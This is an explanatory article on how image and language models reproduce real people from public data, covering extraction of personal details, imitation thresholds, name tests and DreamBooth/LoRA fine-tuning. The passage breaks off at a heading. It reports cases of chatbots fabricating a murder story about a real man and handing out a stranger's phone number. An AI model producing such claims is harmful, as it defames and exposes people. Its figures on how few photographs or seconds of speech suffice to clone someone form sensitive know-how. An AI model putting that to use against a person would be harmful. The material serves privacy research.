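# How AI Models Learn to Reproduce a Specific Person from Public Data, and When They Should Refuse

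## What it means for a model to reproduce a person

Generative AI models learn from very large collections of text, images and recordings, much of which their developers copied from public websites. Some of that material is about particular people, and models reproduce some of it. A model may draw a named actor's face, recite a stranger's phone number or write a passable imitation of a columnist. Researchers want to know how much material about a person a model needs to do this, and developers have to decide when a model should refuse. People discussing either question can easily misunderstand each other, because they mean quite different things when they say that a model "has" someone's data.

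Marta Lind is an invented but ordinary person who works in a university registry. A friend has posted six photographs of her online and tagged her. Her staff page lists her job title, office phone number and work email address. Fifteen years ago, she wrote a few hundred posts on a gardening forum under a nickname. What could a model output about her?

### Five outcomes

In the simplest case, the model copies a training item. It prints the phone number from Lind's staff page digit for digit, or produces one of the six photographs almost unchanged. When researchers get a model to do this, they call it extraction. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses and gave the Pythia models, a family of open research models, the words that preceded each one in the original document. The version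 with 6.9 billion parameters completed 13.6% of them exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, completed 2.7%. A stranger asking about Lind would not normally have the preceding text, so these figures don't measure how often an ordinary question reveals a number.

A model that generates a picture of Lind on a beach she has never visited has reproduced her likeness if her colleagues would recognize her, even though the picture copies no photograph. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) reviews more than a century of lawsuits and finds no objective list of features that defines a likeness. Courts ask what viewers would think. The paper therefore defines a likeness as a visual depiction that identifies a person well enough to leave viewers unsure whether it shows that person. This definition covers only images, but the idea also applies to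 a voice or a writing style. Whether six photographs are enough for an image model to reproduce a likeness depends on the imitation threshold, the number of training images above which the model can draw someone recognizably.

A model can also recall a fact without copying any sentence. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) treats personal data in a language model as a link between a person, a property and a value, such as (Marta Lind, employer, the university). The model holds statistical associations between pieces of text, not a copy of the staff page as a document. If these associations are strong enough, the model reproduces the link in whatever wording the question calls for.

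A model can also infer correct facts about a person that appear in none of its sources. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an early example in which the model could connect a Rutgers University email address with a New Jersey area code by using the university's location. If Lind's forum posts mention frost dates and a train line, a model could work out her town from them. Staufer cites an experiment by Staab and colleagues in which large models predicted traits such as location, gender and income from Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy.

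With email addresses, recall and inference can be hard to tell apart. Many employers build addresses by formula, so a model that has learned the formula can produce Lind's address without having seen it. In *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), most of the correct email predictions under two of the prompt formats did not come from verbatim memorization. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), a study of fine-tuned models, uses real addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron. Its main benchmark derives each person's name from the address, such as "Alice Smith" from alice.smith, so a model can always guess by formula. The study adds control sets to separate such guesses from recall of an address the model had seen.

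The last outcome is fabrication. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen of Trondheim, Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison (Fortune, 2025). Image models also fabricate people. Given an unfamiliar name, they draw a plausible face based on whatever gender and ethnicity the name suggests. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) calls this identity fabrication.

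One reply can contain several of these outcomes. According to The Decoder, in *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*, the false story correctly gave Holmen's home town and the number and gender of his children. It therefore makes more sense to classify individual claims than whole replies. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a study of how chatbots build profiles of their users, uses four labels for claims: grounded in the evidence, reasonable one-step inference, stereotype, and fabricated. The stereotype label is a useful addition because a model that describes a registry employee called Marta as a woman who likes order may be right about Lind without drawing on anything specific to her.

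A correct answer does not reveal how the model arrived at it. In *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) list four possibilities: the model memorized a record, inferred the answer from context, combined scattered clues, or fell back on what is common in the population. They argue that the output alone is not enough to tell which one occurred. However, a correct answer is stronger evidence of training data when it is hard to guess. A random guess at a full date of birth succeeds less than once in 35,000 tries, so a correct date suggests that the model drew on training data, while a correct gender is very weak evidence because it is easy to guess.

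The same caution applies to the main finding in Staufer and Morehouse (2026), *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, the fuller report of that project. Among 303 EU residents who tried the paper's audit tool, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 11 of 50 personal features right at least 60% of the time, including eye and hair color. The paper cites correct answers of "blue eyes" as evidence that the model was not just naming the most common color. But the probe gives the model the first two characters of the true answer, mixed in with random decoys, and "bl" strongly hints at "blue". Correcting for what the model would say about an unnamed person removes some of this problem, but probably not all of it. Results were also more accurate for participants who thought their name gave away their background than for the rest, 50.3% against 28.4%.

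### Four routes to an output

Information about Lind can reach a model's output in four ways, only some of which change the model's weights. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they determine what the model produces.

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a developer trains a model on web-scale data. If Lind's staff page was in that data, it had some effect on the weights, perhaps a negligible one. Fine-tuning is further training on a small, chosen set of examples. Bariach and colleagues describe two techniques, DreamBooth and LoRA, that users apply to add a particular person to an openly available image model. Someone with enough photographs of Lind could do this even if the original developer had never collected one. The effects of both kinds of training are stored in the weights or in a small add-on file of weights, and every copy includes them. Taking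 down the staff page afterwards does not remove them.

The third route is a reference input. A user uploads a photograph of Lind and asks for a new picture of her, and the model copies her features from the upload. The fourth is live search, in which an assistant looks her up on the web and reads the results before answering. Neither route changes the model's weights, but live search can still expose a good deal. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent with full internet access identified users of the technology forum Hacker News from their pseudonymous profiles with high precision, so Lind's gardening nickname may protect her less than it did when she chose it.

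Staufer and Morehouse point out that developers also train models on conversations with users, so an upload today may become training data next year. They add that the "memory" settings in chatbots control notes the application stores about a user. Deleting those notes does not remove what the model learned in training.

Holmen's case shows why it matters whether an answer comes from a model's training or from a web search, since a good search result can hide a false association without removing it from the model. Noyb, the privacy group that filed a complaint on his behalf, said the false story stopped after ChatGPT began to search the web when users asked about people. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported this, along with noyb's concern that the model might still retain the falsehood.

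Outsiders often cannot identify how a model came to give out a person's details. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes Fernando, a Spanish engineer who received at least eight messages and calls between August and October 2026 from people trying to reach an online pharmacy, a bicycle shop and other businesses. Where he could check, the number had mostly come from Google's Gemini Flash, and once from ChatGPT. The models had given out his real number as the contact for businesses unconnected to him. If they had made up a new number each time, they would hardly have produced his eight times, so the cause was probably more stable, such as a web page with the wrong number on it or a default the models fall back on. Gizmodo (2026), summarizing an article by Eileen Guo in MIT Technology Review, mentions a software developer in Israel with the same problem and describes the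 presence of personal details in training data as the assumed cause, which is one of several possible explanations in Fernando's case.

### Tokens, noise and faces as numbers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

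Suppose Lind's office extension has three digits, one token each, and that after her name a model gives the correct digits probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The probability of the full extension is their product, 0.405. A model with no information about her would give each digit a probability of about 0.1, and the full extension about 0.001. A model has memorized a specific item when training on that item makes the model give it a much higher probability than it otherwise would. Researchers usually work with the negative logarithm of the probability, here 0.9 for the first model and 6.9 for the second, so a lower number means a more likely string.

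Most of the image models in this field are diffusion models. In training, the developer adds random noise to captioned pictures, and the model learns to estimate the noise using the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's text, until an image remains. Different starting noise gives different images, but if the model has learned a face for the name in the text, roughly the same face tends to appear each time. Otherwise the faces vary more. Alper and colleagues used this difference to build a test that uses four images per name and needs no photograph of the real person.

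To compare two faces, researchers use a face recognition network that turns each picture into a vector, or list of numbers, called an embedding. Embeddings of the same person should point in nearly the same direction, and cosine similarity measures how closely they align. To calculate it, researchers multiply the matching entries, add up the products and divide by the product of the two vectors' lengths. If embeddings had two numbers instead of the usual hundreds, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0. The reliability of the comparison depends on the recognition network, and such networks are known to work less well for some racial groups.

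### Error rates and AUC

Tests of what a model has learned usually produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which that score counts as a "yes". For example, a test for whether a person's photographs were in a model's training data might give scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 to five people whose photographs were in the data, and 0.6, 0.35, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1 to five people whose photographs were not.

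With the cut-off at 0.5, the test correctly flags three of the first five people, a true-positive rate of 60%, and wrongly flags one of the other five, a false-positive rate of 20%. With the cut-off lowered to 0.25, the test flags everyone who was in the data, but the false-positive rate rises to 40%.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not require choosing a cut-off. It is the chance that a random true case scores above a random false one. The ten people make 25 such pairs, and the true case scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUC is 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

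Even a test with an AUC as high as 0.88 can be nearly worthless for judging whether a particular person was in the data. If this test were run with the 0.5 cut-off on 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in the data, it would correctly flag 60 of those 100 and wrongly flag 1,980 others.

Alper and colleagues used AUC to measure how well their test separated real names from invented ones spelled almost the same way. With the image model Stable Diffusion XL, the AUC was 0.95 for the more famous half of their 1,269 public figures. For the least famous tenth, it was between 0.41 and 0.56 across four models, about what guessing would give. Even those people have Wikipedia entries, and Lind does not. The test could have missed a weak trace of a person, and the four models, from the Stable Diffusion XL and Flux.1 families, are no longer new. Still, given only Lind's name, they would most likely generate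 an invented face.

### What "public data" covers

Lind's photographs, posts and staff page are all public in the sense that a crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, could reach them, but the word "public" covers very different cases. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examined a random 0.1% of DataComp CommonPool, an index of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. An archive copies websites, the dataset's curators extract image links and captions, and anyone who wants to train a model then downloads the images.

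People had deliberately published some of the material that Hong and colleagues found in CommonPool. The researchers estimate that the full dataset contains at least 136,000 images of résumés belonging to people with a public online presence. Lind's staff page is also something she meant to be public. Her forum posts were open to everyone too, but she wrote them for a few dozen gardeners, and it was her friend who decided to post the tagged photographs of her. Hong and colleagues distinguish the data subject, whom the material is about, from the uploader, who may never have asked the subject's permission. CommonPool's curators provided automatic face blurring, but the researchers estimate that it misses at least 100 million faces.

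Official records are a fourth kind of public data. California's privacy law at first counted only lawfully released government records as "publicly available". The California Privacy Rights Act later amended it to include information that people make public themselves or that appears in widely distributed media. The law still protects information that a person has restricted to a specific audience. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has no general exemption for public information.

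Leaked material is the hardest to defend as public. The audit found credit cards, passports and social security numbers, though it is often unclear how each got online. In an earlier dataset, LAION-5B, one person found their leaked medical records. A member of the LAION team answered that the website hosting the images was responsible, since the dataset held only links.

Public status also changes over time. CommonPool draws on web snapshots from 2014 to 2022. When Hong and colleagues tried the links in April 2025, 21.4% failed, about a fifth of them because the researchers lacked permission to access the page. These permission failures made up roughly 4% of all links, and some of the pages were presumably open when the archive copied them and closed later.

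Legal scholars use the term "practical obscurity" for the protection people get when information about them is accessible but scattered and tedious to find. Lind's forum posts had that protection for fifteen years, but Lermen and colleagues conclude that pseudonymous users can no longer count on it. If the only test is whether information is public, those posts are no different from her staff page. Under contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, it matters whom she wrote them for.

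## How many training photographs it takes to draw a named person

Image models from 2022 seem to need a few hundred training photographs of a person to draw a recognizable face. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) studied four such models in *How Many Images Does It Take?* and estimated that the threshold is between 284 and 626 images, depending on the model and on whether the people are celebrities or politicians. Marta Lind's six photographs fall far short of that. However, the estimates come from comparing hundreds of well-known people with one another, which cannot establish the number for any one person.

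### The ideal experiment

A person's imitation threshold is the smallest number of images of them that a model's training data must contain for the model to generate a face recognizable as theirs when given their name.

To measure Lind's threshold directly, researchers would take a large training set without her in it, add k photographs of her, train a model from scratch and ask it for her picture. They would repeat this with different values of k until they found one that works when k − 1 does not. If extra photographs never make the likeness worse, each new model can halve the remaining range, so a search between 1 and 100,000 photographs takes about 17 models. One training run of Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available image models, cost about $600,000. The first version of *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimated that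 finding the threshold for one person would cost about $10 million.

### Comparing people instead of models

The affordable substitute is to use an already trained model. Its training data contains some people thousands of times and others hardly at all, so the researchers can compare people with different counts instead of varying the count for one person. They chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians to study faces, and 400 classical and 400 modern artists to study style. The models were Stable Diffusion 1.1, 1.5 and 2.1 and an earlier related model, LDM. All four were trained on versions of LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, so outsiders can search the training data.

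The first step is to count each person's images. The researchers searched the captions for the name, but on average only 60% of the images they found showed the person. Some captions mention Mary Lee Pfeiffer, for example, because she is Tom Cruise's mother, even though she isn't in the picture. The researchers collected up to ten reference photographs of each person and used a face recognition network to compare them with the images from the caption search. They checked the reference photographs by hand and found that the automatic selection for Miguel Bezos consisted entirely of pictures of Jeff Bezos. Among the reference photographs, faces of the same person had a cosine similarity of at least 0.56 and faces of different people at most 0.36, so the researchers set the cut-off for a match halfway between, at 0.46.

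Next, the model generates 1,000 images per name, 200 for each of five differently worded requests for a close-up portrait. The researchers avoided the wording of the training captions to reduce the chance that the model would copy a training picture.

The imitation score is the average cosine similarity between the generated faces and the ten training photographs that resemble them most. Using all the photographs would understate the likeness. For example, Samuel L. Jackson's training photographs show him at different ages, with and without hair and a beard, but the model draws only a bald, middle-aged Jackson. Scores ran from about 0 for people with few images to about 0.5 for those with the most.

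Finally, the researchers sort the people by image count and use an algorithm called PELT to find where the average score changes. Suppose six people with 5, 40, 150, 420, 900 and 3,000 images score 0.01, 0.03, 0.02, 0.18, 0.22 and 0.20. The first three average 0.02 and the last three 0.20, with little variation inside each group, so the algorithm would place the change at 420 images. If it finds several changes, the researchers take the first as the threshold.

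An algorithm like this describes any curve as a series of flat steps, even if the real rise is gradual. In the 2024 version, most of the curves had a second break at a much higher number of images. For celebrities, it came at 8,571 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 9,650 with Stable Diffusion 2.1. The threshold marks where the faces start to resemble the person, and the likeness apparently keeps improving well beyond it.

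### The estimates

The two versions of the paper give different numbers. The table lists the 2024 estimate first and the 2025 estimate second. LDM appears only in the 2025 version.

| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 364 → 399 | 234 → 284 | 112 → 304 | 198 → 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 364 → 371 | 234 → 302 | 112 → 302 | 198 → 212 |
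| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 → 617 | 369 → 385 | 185 → 330 | 241 → 292 |
| LDM | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |

In 2024, Verma and colleagues summarized their results as "200-600 images" and concluded that models cannot imitate anything that appears fewer than 200 times, but their estimates for art styles went as low as 112. The 2025 version gives a range of 200 to 700, which fits its table.

Every estimate rose from the 2024 analysis to the 2025 one, and the estimate for classical artists nearly tripled with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5. The models were the same, so the change in analysis was enough to move a threshold by almost 200 images. The 2025 figures are averages over 1,000 runs of the algorithm, each on a random subset of the names, which may explain part of the increase. For classical artists with version 1.1, the 2024 analysis also found a second break at 391 images, so the algorithm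 may not reliably pick the same break in that curve.

The 2025 version gives the threshold for celebrities with Stable Diffusion 1.1 as 399 ± 3 in its results table but 399 ± 85 in its text. The two are consistent if 85 is the standard deviation across the 1,000 runs, because dividing it by the square root of 1,000 gives about 3. In that case, the ±3 describes only how precisely the researchers know the average of their runs. The ±85 better indicates how much the threshold depends on which celebrities are in the sample, and with different ones the estimate could easily have been 320 or 480.

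It is unclear why the models differ. Verma and colleagues suspect that version 2.1 has higher thresholds because it uses a different text encoder, the component that turns the user's words into numbers. A result in the 2024 version of their paper supports this: versions 1.1 to 1.5, which share an encoder, all have thresholds for politicians between 234 and 252. But version 2.1 also learned from a different edition of LAION, and the comparison cannot separate the two causes. Training set size alone does not explain the pattern either, since the two models with the highest thresholds are LDM, which had the smallest training set, and version 2.1, which had the largest.

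To check their scores against human judgment, the researchers had 15 people rate 100 generated pictures of 40 celebrities from 1 to 5 for similarity to real photographs. The ratings and the imitation scores produced similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.85. When the researchers counted a rating of 3 or more as a successful imitation, the threshold matched the raters' judgments for 33 of the 40 celebrities (82.5%).

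The correlation is good evidence that the score measures what people see, but the 82.5% agreement is weaker evidence for the exact threshold. Half of the 40 celebrities came from below the threshold, where many cases are easy because 28 of the 400 celebrities have no images in the training data and dozens more have fewer than 50. A threshold of 250 or 600 would probably have matched the raters' judgments nearly as well. For art styles the agreement was 95%, but that figure comes from a single art expert who judged 20 styles.

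As another check, the researchers fine-tuned a model on people and styles it had not seen before and found that it needed about 250 images of each. They compare this with an estimate of 234 for the same model without fine-tuning, which matches the 2024 threshold for politicians. The 2025 version revised that threshold to 284 or 302, so the results agree a little less closely than the comparison suggests, but they still support a threshold in the low hundreds. Other fine-tuning methods can add a person from a few photographs.

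### Second names and group photographs

Some people don't fit the pattern. The actor Thandiwe Newton scores 0.26 with 172 images in the count, well below the threshold, while people with similar counts score 0.01 and 0.04. The researchers found another 12,177 images under the spelling Thandie, which she used for most of her career. The text encoder represents the two spellings almost identically, with a cosine similarity of 0.96, so the model could use what it had learned under one spelling to respond to a request for the other.

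Other people and artists with low counts and high scores also turned out to have second names. The painter Gustav Adolf Mossa has 19 images under his full name and 15,850 under "Mossa" alone, although a bare surname may also match captions about other people. Verma and colleagues write in one passage that all such outliers have much higher true counts than estimated, but in another they attribute only "most" of the celebrities among them to second names. The difference matters for privacy because anyone left unexplained would be someone the model can draw from fewer images than the threshold.

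Other people have many images but low scores. Cacee Cobb is alone in only 6 of her 706 images, and Sofia Hellqvist in 67 of her 1,296. If a caption names one person and the picture shows four, the model has little information about which face belongs to the name. Group photographs account for about 20% of these outliers, and the researchers found no common cause for the rest. They also suspect that politicians have lower thresholds than celebrities because they appear alone in more photographs. Among people with fewer than 1,000 images, politicians had about twice as many such photographs as celebrities.

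### Testing the assumptions

The method assumes that people with equal counts are interchangeable, that nothing else affects both the count and the score, and that every image of a person contributes equally. Verma and colleagues write that all three assumptions hold for their data, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest.

The researchers tested whether people are interchangeable by averaging the score differences between pairs of people whose counts differ by less than 10. The average was 0.0007 for celebrities and 0.0023 for politicians. For artists it was slightly negative, so these must be averages of signed differences, in which positive and negative gaps cancel. Newton's score, for example, is 0.25 above one neighbor's and 0.22 above another's. If one of them comes before her in the list and the other after, the two gaps nearly cancel. An average near zero therefore shows that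 scores do not drift upward within a narrow range of counts, but not that two people with the same count get similar scores.

The assumption that only the number of photographs matters is hard to defend for famous people. Someone with more photographs online probably also has sharper portraits and more accurate captions. The researchers list image resolution, variety and how well the captions match the images as factors that may affect imitation.

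Cobb's group photographs are evidence against the assumption that all images count equally, and the 2024 version includes the caveat that "not all images are created equal". The assumption would also mean that the hundredth copy of a press portrait counts as much as a new photograph.

The counts are probably too low as well. By the time the researchers downloaded the images, about a quarter of the links no longer worked. If the same share was missing for people near the threshold, a count of 399 would correspond to about 540 images in the original collection.

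Counting by caption misses more. The researchers ran face recognition on 100,000 random LAION images, looking for the ten most photographed celebrities in their sample. They found 120 matching faces, of which only 6 came with the person's name in the caption. They regard the miss rate as very low, at most 0.051%, but that is a percentage of all 100,000 images. The caption search missed 95% of the celebrities' own pictures. By the 2024 version's estimate, the method missed 759,000 images of Kate Middleton in the whole collection, more than three times the 220,536 it counted. Some of these matches may be false, since a cut-off that worked perfectly on clean reference photographs can still fail on tens of thousands of random faces. An image without a name may also do little to teach a model which face belongs to the name. It is therefore safest to read the threshold as a count of photographs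 captioned with the person's name. An album that shows Lind fifty times without naming her would hardly bring her closer to it.

Developers can still use the threshold to see roughly which people their model is likely to draw. But the 2024 version also describes imitation thresholds as "guarantors of privacy", and they cannot guarantee it. The algorithm finds the number of training photographs at which the average score rises, and the model can sometimes draw a particular person from far fewer. Verma and colleagues point out that their method gives a threshold for art styles in general, not for Van Gogh's in particular, and the same is true of faces. A low count also doesn't protect a person if a user uploads a photograph of them.

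### Copying a single photograph

A model can reproduce a particular photograph of someone without being able to draw that person in a new setting. This kind of copying depends more on how often that photograph appears in the training data than on how many different photographs of the person there are.

Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, looked for copies of training images in the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They started with duplicated images because these are orders of magnitude more likely to be memorized. The model's 160 million training images make about 13 quadrillion pairs, too many to compare pixel by pixel, so the researchers used CLIP, a network that turns images into embeddings. They counted two images as near-duplicates if their embeddings had a high cosine similarity. They then generated images from the captions of heavily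 duplicated training images and used a statistical test to pick out likely copies. This method recovered close approximations of training images.

They also ran a more controlled experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard research set of 50,000 tiny training pictures of things such as ships and frogs. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) recounts that they trained 16 models, each on a random half of the pictures, and generated about 1.05 million images without any text request. Comparing these with the training set, they found copies of 1,280 different training pictures, or about 2.6% of the set. Someone without access to the training set could not have found the copies this way.

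Both experiments are almost four years old, so their counts are a poor guide to how often a current model copies. Their findings about duplicates remain more useful. If hundreds of websites reused the same portrait of Lind, a model might learn to reproduce that portrait and still be unable to show her on a beach. Three hundred different snapshots with her name in the captions would be more likely to teach the model to draw her in new settings without copying any one photograph.

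The counts behind the imitation thresholds may also include photographs that the models never trained on. Verma and colleagues counted faces in an edition of LAION with 2.3 billion captioned images, but versions of Stable Diffusion close to 1.4 may have trained on a selection of only 160 million.

### Testing a name without the training data

These counts require access to the training data, which the developers of leading image models do not fully disclose. NAMESAKES, a June 2026 dataset and test by Alper and colleagues, needs only the model's output. It compares real names with similar invented ones, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster.

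The main score, dispersion, measures how much the four faces generated for a name differ. Call their embeddings, each rescaled to length 1, e₁ to e₄ and the average ē. Dispersion is the mean squared distance from that average:

δ = ¼ · (‖e₁ − ē‖² + ‖e₂ − ē‖² + ‖e₃ − ē‖² + ‖e₄ − ē‖²)

Because every embedding has length 1, δ equals 1 − ‖ē‖². The embeddings of four identical faces have an average of length 1, so δ is 0. Embeddings of different faces point in different directions, which shortens the average and raises δ. In an example with two pictures and two numbers per embedding, the similar faces (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have the average (0.7, 0.7), so δ is 0.02. The unrelated faces (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) have the average (0.7, 0.1), so δ is 0.5. For the invented names, δ averaged 0.58 with SDXL-Base, the standard version of Stable Diffusion XL.

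The other score, centroid similarity, compares different names. Let ê be the average embedding for a name, rescaled to length 1, and ê′ the same for any other name in the dataset. The score is the highest similarity that the name has with any other:

s = max (ê · ê′)

A model tends to draw a generic face for a name it hasn't learned, and it draws nearly the same face for many other such names, so s is high. A name it has learned should produce a distinct face, so both scores should be low for people the model can draw.

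Alper and colleagues checked the scores against each person's Wikipedia photograph. With SDXL-Base, the two scores together explained 58% of the variation in how closely the generated faces resembled the real one, and dispersion alone explained 55%. With SDXL-Turbo, Flux1-Dev and Flux1-Schnell, the combined figure was between 33% and 44%. These three models are known for producing less varied pictures, so even an unknown name may produce four similar faces.

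The researchers also used the scores to separate real names from invented ones. With SDXL-Base, the AUC was 0.86 over all names, 0.95 for the more famous half, and near chance for the least famous tenth. It was 0.76 for the less famous half, so the model seems to have learned about some people who are far from being stars. The other models had AUCs between 0.77 and 0.79 over all names. These overall figures depend on the mix of people in the dataset and would be lower with more obscure names.

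Newton's two spellings suggest a possible flaw in this design. If a model treats nearly identical names as the same person, an invented name could produce the real person's face, and the test would understate how well the model has learned that face. This does not seem to happen often, since the invented names produced slightly more varied faces than random combinations of first names and surnames did (0.58 against 0.55).

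A more serious limit is that dispersion measures whether the faces resemble one another, not whether they show the right person. If a famous actor were also called Marta Lind, the model might draw the actor all four times, and the test would indicate that the model had learned the name. Alper and colleagues do not account for public figures who share a name, and they advise against using the test on its own to decide whether a model has memorized a particular person.

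The automatic measure of likeness behind these results is also less reliable for some groups, so an audit based on it would be less dependable for them. In a study of 100 celebrities, the measure's correlation with human ratings of similarity was 0.74 for White people, 0.44 for Black people and 0.36 for Asian people. It was 0.65 for men and 0.47 for women.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

None of these studies estimates an imitation threshold for an image model released in 2025 or 2026. Verma and colleagues published revised figures in December 2025, but their models date from 2022, and they write that they cannot know in advance how the threshold would carry over to larger models or larger training sets. NAMESAKES covers somewhat newer models but measures fame by Wikipedia page views, which had a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.53 with likeness, so there is no good way to convert its results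 into a number of photographs.

It isn't clear whether the threshold has risen or fallen. A larger model might learn a face from fewer examples, but a developer can also replace the original captions with descriptions that leave out names, so that a model trains on thousands of pictures of an actor and never learns the actor's name. Users have speculated that the developer of Flux did something like this, because the Flux models are noticeably worse at drawing celebrities. When Alper and colleagues asked for the actor Casey Wilson, the faces from the SDXL models had a similarity of more than 0.37 to her real photograph, and those from the Flux models less than 0.07. A developer with access to its own training captions could count images and estimate a threshold for a current model, but outsiders usually cannot.

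## Copying a face or voice from a few samples

Someone who wants fake pictures of Marta Lind can make them by giving a model photographs of her, even if the model did not learn her face in pretraining. Fine-tuning can work with a handful of photographs, and some current image models need only one. Voice cloning systems need about three seconds of speech.

### Why a few samples are enough

In pretraining, an image model has to learn both how human faces vary and which face belongs to which name. Learning how faces vary takes a huge number of pictures, but they can be of anyone. The model learns from them how a face changes between front and side view, how a smile changes the cheeks, and how light falls on skin. To draw a new person, it then only needs to learn what distinguishes that person from everyone else.

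Fairly little information can be enough to describe a voice. To find pairs of speakers who sound alike, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a network that describes each voice with 192 numbers. They calculated these numbers from a recording of one scripted response.

Pretraining is also an inefficient way to learn one face, since many web captions name someone who isn't in the picture. A person fine-tuning a model can choose clear photographs, label them correctly and train on them repeatedly.

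A few samples still leave out some of a person's features. If a user supplies one photograph of Lind from the front, the model has to invent a plausible profile based on other people's, and her colleagues might notice the difference. But the model can put her in any setting, while older face-swapping software was more limited because it altered an existing picture or video. A diffusion model, as Bariach and colleagues point out, can learn a person's likeness as a concept and draw it from scratch.

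### Tying a new word to a person

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early method for fine-tuning an image model on three to five pictures. Every picture gets the same caption, which combines a rare word with an ordinary noun. For pictures of a particular dog, the caption might be "a [V] dog", where [V] is the rare word. The noun lets the model use what it has already learned about dogs, and the model learns to associate the rare word with this particular dog. A common word like "special" works less well because the model already associates it with other things.

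Training on so few pictures has side effects. The model may start to draw this dog whenever a user asks for any dog, and it may get stuck in the poses from the original pictures. To prevent this, the researchers first have the model generate its own pictures of ordinary dogs, and then train it on both sets together. In simplified form, the training minimizes

L = E(subject) + λ · E(class)

where E(subject) is the model's error on the pictures of the particular dog, E(class) is its error on the pictures of ordinary dogs, and λ determines how much the ordinary dogs count. If someone used Lind's photographs with the noun "woman" and set λ to 0, the model might start giving her face to other women.

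Ruiz and colleagues tested the method on 21 objects and 9 pets, but not on people. Viewers will probably overlook errors in a backpack that they would notice in a face, so the figure of three to five pictures may not apply to faces. Later evidence suggests that the method does work on faces. In *No Way To Steal My Face*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared seven ways of generating pictures of a given person. Faces generated with DreamBooth had an average similarity of 0.53 to the real ones, the middle result in a range from 0.33 to 0.68. Verma and colleagues needed about 250 images per person in their fine-tuning check, so the number of images needed depends heavily on the method.

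DreamBooth in its original form changes all of a model's weights, and the result is a complete new copy of the model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. A model's weights are arranged in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For each matrix W₀ that LoRA adapts, it learns two narrow matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W₀:

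W = W₀ + α · B · A

The factor α controls how strongly the add-on affects the output. If W₀ is 1,000 by 1,000, it contains a million numbers. With B at 1,000 by 8 and A at 8 by 1,000, training adjusts only 16,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. This restricts what the add-on can change, but adding one person to a model that can already draw people apparently doesn't require a large change.

*LoRAShield* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical LoRA for an image model at about 100 megabytes, while a full model often takes up more than 5 gigabytes. Users can also load several LoRAs at once, for example one for a person and another for a style. Someone who has never seen the original photographs can therefore download a person's likeness and combine it with other LoRAs.

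### Ready-made models of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined every model variant tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website where users share image models. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads in total, and 80% were also tagged "LoRA". An initial check indicated that models with the "Celebrity" tag were almost always meant to produce photorealistic images of identifiable people.

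The count depends on how uploaders tagged their models, and it leaves out models that people made privately or shared elsewhere. Several of the counted models may also show the same person. The number of downloads doesn't measure how many pictures people generated, since a user can make any number with one file.

Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and another hosting site, Hugging Face, for model variants with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names. They removed rarely used ones and labeled the remaining 15,349 by hand, based on names and descriptions. About 2,080 were meant to depict identifiable people, and 96% of these depicted women. Models of identifiable people made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants. Flux came out in August 2024, and uploads of "Celebrity" models rose sharply that month.

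Most of the 100 most downloaded models depicted actors or musicians, and 14 depicted performers in adult films. But the "Celebrity" tag also covered people who were hardly famous, including someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Many tags and descriptions suggested sexual use. Of the 2,804 people who uploaded such models, about half shared only one, while one user shared 975.

The paper reports that people can make such a model with as few as 20 images. This number comes from uploaders' descriptions and from guidance on Civitai, which suggested 20 to 30 images for Flux. Some of the most popular models used around 200. The researchers did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, so they could not check how good a likeness 20 images produce. But uploaders have no obvious reason to understate the number, so it is probably a fair guide to common practice, though not a minimum.

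### One photograph

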